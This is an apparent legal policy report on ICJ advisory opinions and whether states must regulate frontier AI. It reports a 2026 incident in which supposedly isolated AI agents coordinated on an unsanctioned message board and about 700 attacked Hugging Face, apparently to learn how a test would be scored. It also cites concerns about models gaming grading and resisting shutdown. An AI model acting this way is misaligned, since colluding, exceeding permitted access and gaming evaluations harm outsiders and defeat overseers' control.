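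Israel moved parts of the route of its West Bank barrier, but mainly because of its own Supreme Court. Nine days before the ICJ's 2004 opinion, that court ordered changes to one stretch that it found disproportionately harmed Palestinian villagers. In 2005 it considered the opinion with respect but declined to follow its conclusion, saying the ICJ had lacked facts about security. It still ordered the government to reconsider another stretch. Construction continued, and by the early 2020s about 65 per cent of the planned route had been built, according to the UN's humanitarian office.

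The General Assembly also created a register of damage for the wall in 2006. Its office in Vienna has collected tens of thousands of claims, and nobody has paid any of them. This register was a precedent for the climate register Vanuatu proposed, but it gave finance ministries little reason to worry about having to pay claims.

### Chagos: six years to a treaty, and then a halt

The Chagos case is the best evidence that an opinion can change what a powerful state does. Britain separated the islands from Mauritius in 1965, before Mauritian independence, and removed the inhabitants to make way for an American base on Diego Garcia. In February 2019 the Court advised, by 13 votes to 1, that the separation had left the decolonisation of Mauritius incomplete. Britain replied that the opinion was not binding and ignored the General Assembly's six-month deadline to leave.

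In 2021, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had to decide whether it could hear a maritime boundary dispute between Mauritius and the Maldives while Britain still claimed the Chagos Islands. It held that it could, because the Court's findings had legal effect even though the opinion was not binding, and that Britain's claim was no longer a serious obstacle. Later that year, the Universal Postal Union stopped recognising the stamps Britain issued for the territory.

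Britain opened negotiations in November 2022, less than four years after the opinion, and signed a treaty in May 2025. Mauritius would get sovereignty, and Britain would keep control of Diego Garcia for 99 years in return for annual payments. The British government said that further legal rulings could otherwise threaten the military base there. Britain may have had other motives, but this explanation fits the sequence of events. On this account, the opinion put pressure on Britain by making its hold on a base it wanted to keep less secure.

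The treaty has been signed but is still not in force, according to Santos (2026), in *Chagos Islands Deal Review*. President Trump criticised it in January 2026 and again in September, when he called it a "terrible deal". *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (Melley, 2026) reports that the British defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said on 23 September that Britain could not go ahead without American support. CNA's *UK says will revisit Chagos deal after latest Trump criticism* (2026) reports that Britain would rework the agreement. Britain still administers the islands, more than seven years after the Court advised it to leave as rapidly as possible.

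### Slow influence or visible weakness

Supporters of advisory opinions can argue that they limit the legal positions governments and courts can take. After the 2019 opinion, Britain could not rely on its claim to Chagos even in a case between two other states. After the 2004 opinion, European governments could not treat the legality of the wall as an open question. These changes took years and came more through tribunals, postal officials and labelling rules than through any decision to obey the Court. On this view, the General Assembly's refusal to add "as appropriate" to the climate resolution matters more than the eight votes against the resolution, because the refusal keeps the Court's reading of the law as the starting point for the next dispute.

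The sceptical case rests on how states have behaved. The objecting state has not done what the Court advised in any of the three cases. Each ignored deadline also makes the next one easier to ignore, and opponents of the nuclear and climate opinions quote the qualifications in both. Chagos supports the sceptics too, because a single ally's objection stopped a treaty that six years of legal pressure had produced.

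There is strong evidence that earlier opinions influenced how states argued, but only weak evidence that they changed what states did without some other source of pressure. Britain negotiated because it had one act to reverse, could keep the base, and feared more litigation. Israel and the nuclear powers believed their security was at stake, and nobody could impose a comparable penalty on them. For a country that depends on oil exports, the climate opinion looks more like the nuclear case because it names no state, leaves the decision on each project open, and affects a central national interest.

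Ordinary courts are more willing to use the climate opinion than the court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. In 1999 a Scottish judge relied partly on the nuclear opinion to acquit three women who had damaged equipment linked to Britain's nuclear submarines, but Scotland's highest criminal court rejected that reasoning in 2001. Drilled reports that Greenpeace used the climate opinion in a successful claim against the Dutch government over protection for the Caribbean island of Bonaire, and that a Brazilian judge cited it in August 2025 when she ordered a coal mine and power plant to stop operating. An appeal court has suspended the Brazilian order, saying the judge had strayed into making policy.

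Ralph Regenvanu, Vanuatu's climate minister, expects the Opinion to have its greatest effect in domestic courts, where citizens can sue their own governments. If he is right, it will most affect producers such as Norway, Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom, which voted for the resolution and whose judges can rule against them. Together, those four pump far less oil than the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran, which voted against it.

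## Whether existing law already requires states to prevent an AI catastrophe

No international court has decided whether a state must stop companies on its territory from building dangerous AI. Lawyers who think states have this duty rely on the rules that the International Court of Justice applied to greenhouse gases, or on closely related ones. They are concerned with catastrophic AI development, which means building or releasing AI that creates a serious risk of mass harm or of permanent loss of human control. This danger arises mainly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

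Existing law probably requires governments to take some action to prevent an AI catastrophe. The strongest basis is their duty to protect the lives of people on their own territory. It is harder to show that a state owes such a duty to other states. The Court has developed the modern duty to prevent harm only for the environment, and governments have agreed on very little that a judge could use to decide what a careful state would do about AI.

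### The argument from precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make the fullest case for a duty. They published it in March 2025, four months before the Opinion. In outline, they argue that:

1. When a threat is serious or irreversible, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay. This is the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law.
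2. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats, including threats from private companies. Read with the precautionary principle, it covers grave threats that remain uncertain.
3. AI may threaten human survival, so states must regulate it.

They accept that scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, and claim only that nobody can rule it out. An advanced system might resist attempts to switch it off, or pursue a badly specified goal in ways its designers never intended. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

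The claim about precaution is more contentious. The best-known version of the principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, concerns measures to prevent environmental degradation (para. 158). Druzin and colleagues point out that the principle has since spread to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and that a European Union court has extended it to health and consumer safety. They also recall the climate negotiations of 1991, when the science was less settled and Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations said "The proof, we fear, will kill us," arguing that small islands could not wait for conclusive proof.

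Their footnotes cite the contrary authorities. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body said that precaution, at least outside environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation". In 2006 a panel of the same organisation noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that precaution in general international law covers only the environment.

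The Opinion has since settled part of this dispute, but not in a way that supports the argument. The Court treated precaution as a guide to interpreting and applying other rules (para. 161), and as part of the diligence a state owes under the duty to prevent environmental harm (para. 294). Precaution therefore affects how careful a state must be once it has a duty, but does not create the duty. A month later the Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, also made precaution part of due diligence, in a resolution that covers only the environment beyond national jurisdiction.

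Druzin and colleagues also want developers to have to prove a model is safe before they put it on the market. They concede that this version of the principle lacks sufficient international support, and in the pulp mills case the Court declined to use the principle to reverse the burden of proof.

Critics answer that precaution would give up large and certain benefits to avoid a speculative risk. The law professor John McGinnis wants regulators to wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle who nevertheless accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The Rio Declaration calls for "cost-effective" measures, which supports mandatory safety tests more easily than a ban.

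The right to life is a better foundation, because states have unquestionably accepted it. The Human Rights Committee interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights as obliging states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats that don't come from the state or from any human being. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to mudslides, a rubbish tip and a reservoir. For dangerous activities, it expects governments to regulate "the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity". A government that required nothing of frontier AI developers would struggle to show that it had done this.

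It is less clear how close the threat has to be. When the police fail to protect someone from a killer, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether they knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk". Druzin and colleagues prefer the Committee's broader test, and cite its 2022 decision on the Torres Strait Islanders as an example of a threat 10 to 15 years away. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life in that case, reasoning that 10 to 15 years left Australia time to protect the islanders. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from AI if the danger is that distant, but not if it may be three years away.

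People can also invoke the right to life more easily against their own state than against a foreign one. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepts that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people outside its territory when the cause lies within it. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in April 2024, when it rejected a complaint by six young people in Portugal against 32 other countries over their emissions. This limit matters less for AI than for climate change, because a true catastrophe would also kill people in the developer's own country. But those people may have nowhere to complain, because the United States has joined the Covenant but does not let individuals take complaints to the Committee, and China has never ratified the Covenant.

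*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) makes a similar argument with more confidence, and also relies on the Genocide Convention. It argues that the Convention may require states to protect people from killers who are not state agents, which would probably include AI systems. This second argument is weak because genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and a system that killed people indiscriminately would not obviously meet that definition.

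### Harm that is not environmental

Another state could invoke the duty to prevent significant harm only if that duty protects more than the environment. The Court has said that the environment represents "the very health of human beings" (para. 155). This might support applying the duty to a pandemic that someone designed using AI, but it would not do so for a crippled banking system.

The duty has roots outside environmental law, however. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court held Albania responsible for the damage that mines had done to British warships. It never established who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. In the Opinion, the Court acknowledged that it had derived the environmental duty from a general "no harm principle", and cited the Corfu Channel judgment (para. 133). A lawyer can therefore argue that the environmental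 duty is one application of a broader rule that also applies to AI.

A drawback of applying the Corfu Channel rule to AI is that it forbids a state only from "knowingly" allowing the harmful use of its territory. Albania could watch its own coast, but a government that can see a data centre still cannot tell whether a model running there has learned to deceive its operators unless someone tests the model and reports the results. Even experts may struggle to tell, since machine-learning systems often work through complex models that are hard to interpret, as Marques (2026) notes in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*. If knowledge were always required, a government that avoided looking could be legally safer than one that looked. The environmental duty avoids this perverse result because it requires a state to actively seek the information it needs to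 judge a risk (para. 283).

Due diligence also applies outside environmental law. When the Court explained what the standard means for climate change, it drew on a judgment about genocide in Bosnia (paras 135 and 137). This helps show that judges can apply it to very different dangers. But the duty in the Bosnian case came from a treaty, and no equivalent treaty exists for AI.

The broadest written statement of the duty to prevent harm is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). Several of its provisions suit AI well:

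- Harm means harm to "persons, property or the environment" (Article 2).
- A low probability of disastrous harm is enough to trigger the duty (Article 2).
- A state must take steps to identify dangerous activities, and must keep doing so (commentary to Article 3, para. 5).
- An activity that seemed safe at first can fall under the articles later, for example because scientists discover a hidden weakness (commentary to Article 1, para. 15).

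The obstacle is in Article 1, which covers only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude harm from monetary and social policies. It explained that the activity must have a physical quality, and that the harm must flow from that quality. In its example of a weapons stockpile, an accidental explosion would be a physical consequence of storing the weapons, but an attack with them would not, because storing weapons does not mean that anyone will use them in war.

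The example suggests different answers for misuse and for loss of control. If terrorists use a model to design a pathogen, the harm depends on their decision, as it does when an army fires stored weapons. If developers lose control of a model and it disables power stations abroad, no human has decided to attack anyone, so the event is more like the explosion. The comparison is imperfect because explosives are dangerous because of their chemistry, while a model is dangerous because of what it computes.

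In an earlier draft from June 2001, the International Law Commission (2001) wrote that the consequence must arise "in response to a natural law", and not from "an intervening policy decision". The final commentary omits both phrases, which leaves slightly more room for the argument about AI. But it gives no reason for the change, so a court should not read much into it.

The articles are not binding in themselves. States had concluded no treaty based on them by 2015, according to the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*. To show that states accept a duty to prevent harm to people and property, the Commission relied partly on treaties about nuclear accidents and space objects. Each of those treaties covers a known danger that governments had chosen to regulate.

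Government statements about cyberattacks are the closest thing to direct evidence of what legal duties states accept for software. At least a dozen states, including Estonia, France, Germany, Japan and Norway, regard due diligence in cyberspace as binding. Costa Rica also applies the duty to non-physical harm, such as incitement to violence through digital technology. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel have said that no such customary rule exists yet, and UN documents treat due diligence in this area as a voluntary norm.

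Some scholars consider this a dispute about a label, because a patchwork of older duties already protects states and individuals online. *Handle with Care* (Coco and Dias, 2023), a chapter written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, examined due diligence obligations for AI. The patchwork argument is reasonable, but it does not remove the American objection, which matters because many leading frontier developers are American.

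### Climate law and AI law compared

The Court had an unusually full record when it wrote the Opinion. Judges considering AI would have much less.

| | Climate change | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties | Nearly every state has joined the main climate treaties | A Council of Europe convention, with wide exceptions |
| Agreed limit | 1.5°C of warming | None |
| Science | More than 30 years of IPCC reports, whose summaries governments approve line by line | The International AI Safety Report since 2025, and a new UN panel |
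| Harm | Measured, and already significant | Some measured harm, but the catastrophe is still a forecast |

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in May 2024, was the first binding international treaty on AI. It requires parties to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. But it does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out most research and development on systems not yet available for use, even though a company could lose control of a model during that period. Druzin and colleagues add that the convention does not specifically address the risk of extinction.

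Most other international texts on AI are non-binding, but the Court allows non-binding standards to inform what diligence requires (para. 287). The OECD's AI principles, for example, call for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm. A judge could reasonably ask why a government had not required its developers to have such a mechanism, although the principles do not specify how reliable it must be.

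The lack of detailed treaties on frontier AI helps a claimant in one way. Saudi Arabia could argue that detailed climate treaties displaced the general law, but no government can make the same argument about frontier AI.

The scientific bodies are also much younger. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts first published in January 2025 and updated in February 2026. It reviews the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI and records wide disagreement about how likely loss of control is. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and whose mandate excludes military uses.

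A court could treat the work of either body as the best available science, but that work would help it less than the IPCC's reports did in the climate proceedings. All the participants in those proceedings accepted the IPCC's authority. On AI, both sides could cite the same report, one to show the danger and the other to show how uncertain it is.

### What governments could know by December 2026

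The International Law Commission's test of risk is objective. It depends on what "a properly informed observer" knew or ought to have known, so a government's failure to notice a risk is no defence. In November 2023, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, recognising that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or unintentionally. The declaration may later be used as evidence of what those governments knew, as President Johnson's 1965 remarks on carbon dioxide were in the climate hearings.

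The most concrete evidence since then is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

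The incident shows that a leading developer can lose control of many agents at once, and that those agents can harm outsiders. It does not show that the agents could resist a determined effort to shut them down, or that they wanted power for its own sake. Both companies are American, so it is also not a clear example of cross-border harm. But the Court said a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" (para. 294), and it would be hard to argue that the incident was not such an indication.

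Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, goes much further. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. METR's account of the agents' motive fits this concern but does not establish his timetable, which is one expert's judgement.

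In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will largely determine how fast it affects the world. They see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this leads to superintelligence. A government defending a light regime would probably cite them before Christiano. But they also want institutional reform, and call society's resilience to AI the most neglected defence against its risks. Their disagreement with Christiano therefore bears more on which measures a careful government should take than on whether it may do nothing.

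Some harm has also been measured. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all it had seen. This is evidence for ordinary cybersecurity regulation, but it has little bearing on the risk of extinction.

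Judges would still need a way to treat a small chance of an enormous loss. If the law multiplied the two, a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people would count as 80 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance as 8,000. Almost any doomsday scenario would then justify strict regulation. The Court said that the standard of care rises with both probability and seriousness (para. 275), but the requirement of plausible indications limits which risks count. Evidence that real systems have escaped their operators' control can meet that requirement, though a thought experiment probably cannot.

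### A failure to regulate, with no permit to revoke

A claim against a state over an oil field can start with the licence the state granted, but in most countries a company needs no comparable permission to train a frontier model. The company may need planning consent for the data centre and a grid connection, but officials do not decide whether the model is safe to build. A claim over a frontier model would therefore be that the state had failed to regulate the company, which the Court accepts as a possible breach (para. 428).

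Several governments now regulate frontier developers to some extent. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) summarises three American state laws. California's, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with annual revenue above US$500 million, and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

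At the federal level, the main commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the American state laws. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Druzin and colleagues say the Act does not directly address the risk of extinction, but the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among the risks developers should examine. China requires companies to complete a security assessment and register before they offer many generative AI services to the public, but those rules do not cover research kept inside the company. None of these laws requires a developer to obtain a safety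 licence before training a model.

A state cannot defend itself by saying that its own law gave it no power to act. The authority for this is an 1872 arbitration over the *Alabama*, a ship built by a private British shipyard during the American Civil War, which raided the Union's merchant ships. Britain argued that a government need only take the care it ordinarily takes in domestic matters. As the International Law Commission recounts, the tribunal criticised Britain for overlooking its duty to amend its laws when they were insufficient. The case closely parallels that of unregulated AI companies, and the harm was not environmental. But Britain and the United States had agreed in a treaty on the rules the tribunal should apply, and Britain had not accepted that those rules were already law when the ship sailed. The case is therefore stronger support for the point about inadequate laws than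 for a general duty to prevent harm.

If the Court's account of due diligence did extend to AI, it could translate roughly as follows.

| Element | What a government with frontier developers might have to do | What a court would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and enforcement (paras 281–282) | Adopt binding safety rules and check that companies follow them | How strict the rules must be without an agreed limit such as 1.5°C |
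| Information (para. 283) | Obtain the companies' test results and employ people who can interpret them | How far it may rely on the companies' own tests |
| Risk assessment (paras 295–298) | Require an assessment before a company trains or releases a much more capable model | Whether training alone creates enough risk |
| Notification (para. 299) | Warn and consult other states about serious risks | How much it may withhold for security reasons |
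| Co-operation (para. 304) | Try in good faith to agree on collective action, though not necessarily a treaty | Whether this customary duty applies outside environmental law |

The easiest breach to prove would be a state having no rules at all, and the next easiest would be a state failing to respond to a warning. If a government learned that a developer's AI agents had attacked outside systems, and then neither investigated nor changed its rules, a claimant could base its case on that inaction and would not have to prove disputed claims about superintelligence.

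The United States could argue that it has responded. The Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026) reports that California sued over the Hugging Face attack. Under international law, the conduct of California's government counts as conduct of the United States, so the lawsuit and the state's safety law both support the US defence. If the federal government blocked such laws without replacing them, it would weaken that defence.

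It would be much harder to show that existing rules are too weak. Publishing a safety framework might be enough or almost worthless, depending on what it contains and whether anyone checks it. A judge can compare an oil field's emissions with a carbon budget, but AI has no equivalent figure, and experts disagree about which tests would reveal a dangerous model.

In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to US$200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the European Commission has announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres. Such funding does not by itself make a company's conduct the state's own. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) cites the Court's 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, in which financing and equipping a rebel force, and even helping to choose its targets, were not enough without effective control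 of the operation. If an army or a government laboratory runs the system itself, that test does not apply, because the state is responsible for its own organs even when software makes the individual decisions.

Funding can still be part of the state's own breach. The Court listed subsidies among the ways a state may fail to protect the climate (para. 427). By the same reasoning, a government that paid for faster AI development without requiring any safety work would find it hard to claim that it had used all the means at its disposal. It would have a much stronger case if it made the money conditional on testing and security, and it could enforce those conditions through the contract.

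More than one state may be responsible for the same model. A company might have its headquarters in California, train in a data centre in the Gulf, and sell access everywhere. Under the International Law Commission's articles, the fact that an activity takes place in a state's territory is conclusive evidence that the state has jurisdiction over it, and where several states have jurisdiction, each must comply. The country with the data centre could not avoid its obligations by arguing that the United States is responsible. But if it hosts the machines and has no specialists, its lack of capacity would affect how much a court could expect of it.

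The remedy would differ too. A state that had failed to regulate AI would have no licence to revoke, so it would have to create new controls, such as a law, an inspectorate or a power to halt training. Courts usually give governments wide discretion over how to comply, so an order to regulate would be less precise than an order to cancel a licence. The government might pass a weak law that satisfied the order only formally, and the claimant would have to return to court to challenge it.

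Causation would sometimes be easier to prove than in a climate case, because a disaster might come from a single model made by one company. Compensation is still the less useful remedy. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that work on AI governance has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected who pays afterwards, especially across borders, and it outlines a global compensation system. Such a system would be valuable after a large cyberattack, but the worst outcomes might leave no court or claimant. It therefore matters a great deal that a state can commit a breach before any harm occurs (para. 433).

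It is uncertain who could bring such a claim early enough. Brunnée infers from the Opinion that states owe every part of the climate duty, including procedural steps such as risk assessment, to all other states. A threat to human survival concerns all states at least as much as climate change does. But the Court based its finding on the common interest in protecting shared parts of the environment such as the atmosphere (para. 440), and it has never said that states also owe the general no-harm duty to all other states.

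### Whether the Court would be making new law

Governments that oppose a duty could accept most of the evidence about risk and still argue that existing law does not impose one. The Court cannot anticipate rules that states have not made (para. 100). On climate change, it had its 1996 opinion, a set of widely accepted treaties, and participants who mostly agreed that the duty applied. On AI, it would have one convention with wide exceptions, a few recent statutes and a collection of promises. If a government negotiates voluntary commitments with companies and says that diligence in cyberspace is optional, it apparently does not believe it is legally bound, and that belief is evidence against a customary rule. The judges would also have to extend the duty to prevent harm in two ways, from environmental damage to other kinds of damage and from measured harm to predicted harm.

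This objection probably defeats any claim that the full climate standard already applies to AI. The best reply is that an existing rule can cover a new danger, so the lack of practice specific to AI would matter only if AI needed its own rule. When the Court advised on nuclear weapons in 1996, no treaty banned their use everywhere, and many of the humanitarian principles it applied were older than those weapons. It held that the principles cover past, present and future weapons. It did much the same with greenhouse gases, which nobody had in mind when the Court decided Corfu Channel in 1949.

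The reply is strongest for the right to life, which states have accepted and courts have applied to dangers as different as floods and rubbish tips without waiting for a treaty on each. It is fairly strong for the no-harm principle, provided the government knew of the danger. Together, the right and the principle could support a finding that a state must supervise frontier developers to some extent, find out what they are building, and act on credible warnings. They could not support a legal limit on model size or a general pause in training, because states have agreed on nothing from which a judge could derive either.

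The 1996 opinion also gives governments a counterargument, because the Court left open the case of a state whose survival is at stake. A government that sees advanced AI as essential to its survival, and believes a rival will build it first, would ask the Court to leave the same question open.

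## How states could request an opinion on AI, and what could stop them

An authorised UN body must ask the Court for an opinion before it can consider whether states have a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe. As of early December 2026, no government or UN body appears to have proposed such a request. A determined group of states could probably win the necessary vote in the General Assembly. Wording a question that leads to a useful answer would be harder, and so would getting the answer while it still applies to the technology.

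### Proposals so far

The closest published proposal is *Autonomous Weapons*, a September 2025 article in a University of Aberdeen postgraduate journal. It argues that the Court should address weapons that can attack without a human decision, in either a contentious case or an advisory opinion, before such weapons fully replace human soldiers.

The Court could carry out part of this proposal by explaining how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, as it did for nuclear weapons in 1996. But the proposal would also have the judges say whether states should consider a ban, which is a decision for governments, not for the Court (para. 100). An opinion limited to weapons would also not cover a civilian company that lost control of a model.

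The better-known campaigns ask for new agreements rather than an advisory opinion. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called in August for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on risks that no AI developer may take. With less than a month left, governments have announced no such agreement. Koh and Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026) that technology leaders' own warnings make urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI necessary. Harold Koh was the US State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, so the interest extends beyond activists.

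A treaty campaign and a request to the Court can interfere with each other. The ICRC (2026) says that existing law already restricts autonomous weapons but "does not provide all the answers", and that new binding rules are urgently needed. A government that wanted the Court to find no duty could quote this call for new rules as an admission that the law has a gap. Sponsors of an AI request would have to argue consistently that existing law sets a minimum and that a treaty would add detail.

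### The General Assembly route

The General Assembly is the obvious place to seek an opinion, because no state has a veto there. In the Security Council, the United States and China could each block a request.

The General Assembly can request an opinion without consensus or a very large majority. Its 1994 request on nuclear weapons passed with 64 per cent of the votes cast for or against, so it evidently did not apply the two-thirds rule it uses for important questions. Opponents of an AI request might try to invoke that rule, which covers recommendations on international peace and security. The sponsors could cite the 2004 opinion on Israel's wall, in which the Court said that a request for an opinion is not in itself a recommendation about a dispute or situation.

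The General Assembly had been adopting resolutions against the use of nuclear weapons since 1961 when it asked the Court for an opinion on them. United Nations University's *Cases of Practice* lists seven of these resolutions. They helped less than their sponsors had hoped. The Court found that they did not prove a customary rule, because many states had voted against some of them and others had abstained. States seeking an opinion on AI have no comparable series of resolutions. They could first seek a resolution that recognises a duty to supervise dangerous AI, but a badly divided vote would become evidence against that duty.

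### Why the World Health Organization failed

Campaigners could seek a request through a UN specialised agency, since several already work on AI and one might have a friendlier majority, but the Court could refuse to answer. In May 1993, the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the Court whether a state's use of nuclear weapons in war would, given the effects on health and the environment, breach the state's obligations under international law, including the WHO's constitution. More than three years later, the Court refused to answer, by 11 votes to 3.

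The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) sets out three conditions for an agency's request in paragraph 10: the agency must be authorised to make it, the question must be a legal one, and the question must fall within the scope of the agency's activities. The WHO's request about nuclear weapons met the first two conditions but not the third. According to the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, the WHO's work does not depend on whether the act that made people ill was lawful, so doctors would have to treat the victims of a nuclear attack in the same way whether or not the attack was lawful.

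The judges also relied on the "principle of speciality". States have general powers, but an international organisation has only the powers its members gave it and any others it needs to do its job. The Court added that responsibility for the use of force and the regulation of armaments belongs to the United Nations itself, not to its specialised agencies. On the same day, it answered the General Assembly's broader question about nuclear weapons.

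On this reasoning, the Court would probably reject a WHO request about catastrophic AI in general. The WHO may take preventive measures against the health effects of any hazardous activity, including an engineered pandemic, but that power does not entitle it to ask whether a government broke the law by failing to regulate an AI company. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, has a stronger connection to AI because its members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. It could ask the Court what the recommendation means, but the answer would be of little use because the recommendation is not binding.

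An agency can still ask about its own treaties. In 2023 the International Labour Organization asked the Court whether one of its conventions protects the right to strike. The WHO could ask what its International Health Regulations require a government to report when someone has used AI to make a dangerous pathogen. A clear answer would help health ministries, but it would not cover an AI model that disabled power grids. Judge Oda recorded that the WHO's legal counsel had repeatedly warned the organization that it was not competent to request the nuclear opinion. An agency considering an AI request should take such advice more seriously than the WHO did.

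### Regional human rights courts

Any member of the Organization of American States can ask the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for an opinion on its own, without a vote. Chile and Colombia did so in January 2023, asking about the climate emergency. A few months earlier, Mexico had asked about the effects of private arms companies on human rights, according to the Corte Interamericana de Derechos Humanos' *Función Consultiva*. Mexico's question is a useful model for AI because it also concerned a dangerous product that private companies make in one country and that harms people in another.

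The Inter-American Court's case law on cross-border harm is also unusually favourable, and Druzin and colleagues argue that it applies to any threat to life, including one from AI. But the United States, home to the leading AI developers, has never joined the American Convention on Human Rights and would probably treat an opinion from this court as irrelevant.

In Africa, campaigners may be able to request an opinion without a government's help. *Africa's Advisory Opinion Request* (Tigre and Samuel, 2025) describes how a coalition of non-governmental organisations, led by the Pan African Lawyers Union, asked the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights for a climate opinion in May 2025. The lawyers' union has the African Union recognition that an organisation needs to make such a request, but most AI campaign groups do not. An African opinion could set out what governments owe their citizens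 when foreign companies release models in their markets, but it would barely address training runs in California or Hangzhou.

The European Court of Human Rights is a poor forum for such a campaign. Under Protocol 16 to the European Convention, the highest courts of participating countries can ask it for advice, but only about a case already before them. Someone would first have to sue over AI in one of those countries and take the case to its highest court.

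A regional opinion is more useful as preparation for a request to the International Court of Justice than as a substitute for one. Le Moli (2026), in *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability*, finds that the three climate opinions of 2024 and 2025 share a legal core, including a stringent duty of due diligence. The Court took the word "stringent" from the law of the sea tribunal. The Inter-American climate opinion took about 30 months, so sponsors who waited for a regional opinion before going to the General Assembly could easily spend five years on both opinions.

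### A sample question

A request on AI could follow the plan of resolution 77/276, which the United Nations text of the Opinion reproduces:

> Having particular regard to the Charter of the United Nations ...

The opening list contains only existing law, which protects the request from the charge that it asks the judges to legislate. The list needs both human rights covenants because the United States has ratified only the one on civil and political rights, and China only the one on economic and social rights. Both countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which obliges each party to prevent anyone on its territory from developing biological weapons. A claimant could argue that this includes stopping a company from selling an AI model that guides users through developing them. The argument might fail, because the convention is about weapons and does not mention tools that might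 help someone make one.

The list leaves out the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment because naming it could encourage opponents to argue that the request concerns only environmental damage. The Court could still consider that duty when explaining due diligence. The list includes a state's older obligation not to allow harmful use of its territory because it has never depended on environmental harm.

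The question names no state or company, for the same reasons that the climate request named none, although everyone would still know which countries have frontier developers. The phrase "public bodies or private companies" covers both government laboratories and start-ups.

The question also does not mention military AI. Referring to weapons would raise self-defence and the unresolved argument about what a state may do when its survival is at stake. Excluding military AI would be worse, because a government could escape the duty by moving a project into its defence ministry. Leaving the point open lets the judges decide how far the duty extends, although some participants would certainly press them on it.

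The definition deliberately covers only two kinds of harm. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), an expert roundtable report, covers seven areas, from psychological manipulation and children's safety to lethal autonomous weapons. All may deserve regulation, but if the definition included them all, each participant could discuss a different subject. A fixed threshold, such as 10,000 deaths, would be clearer than "very large numbers", but it would also invite months of bargaining and look like a new rule.

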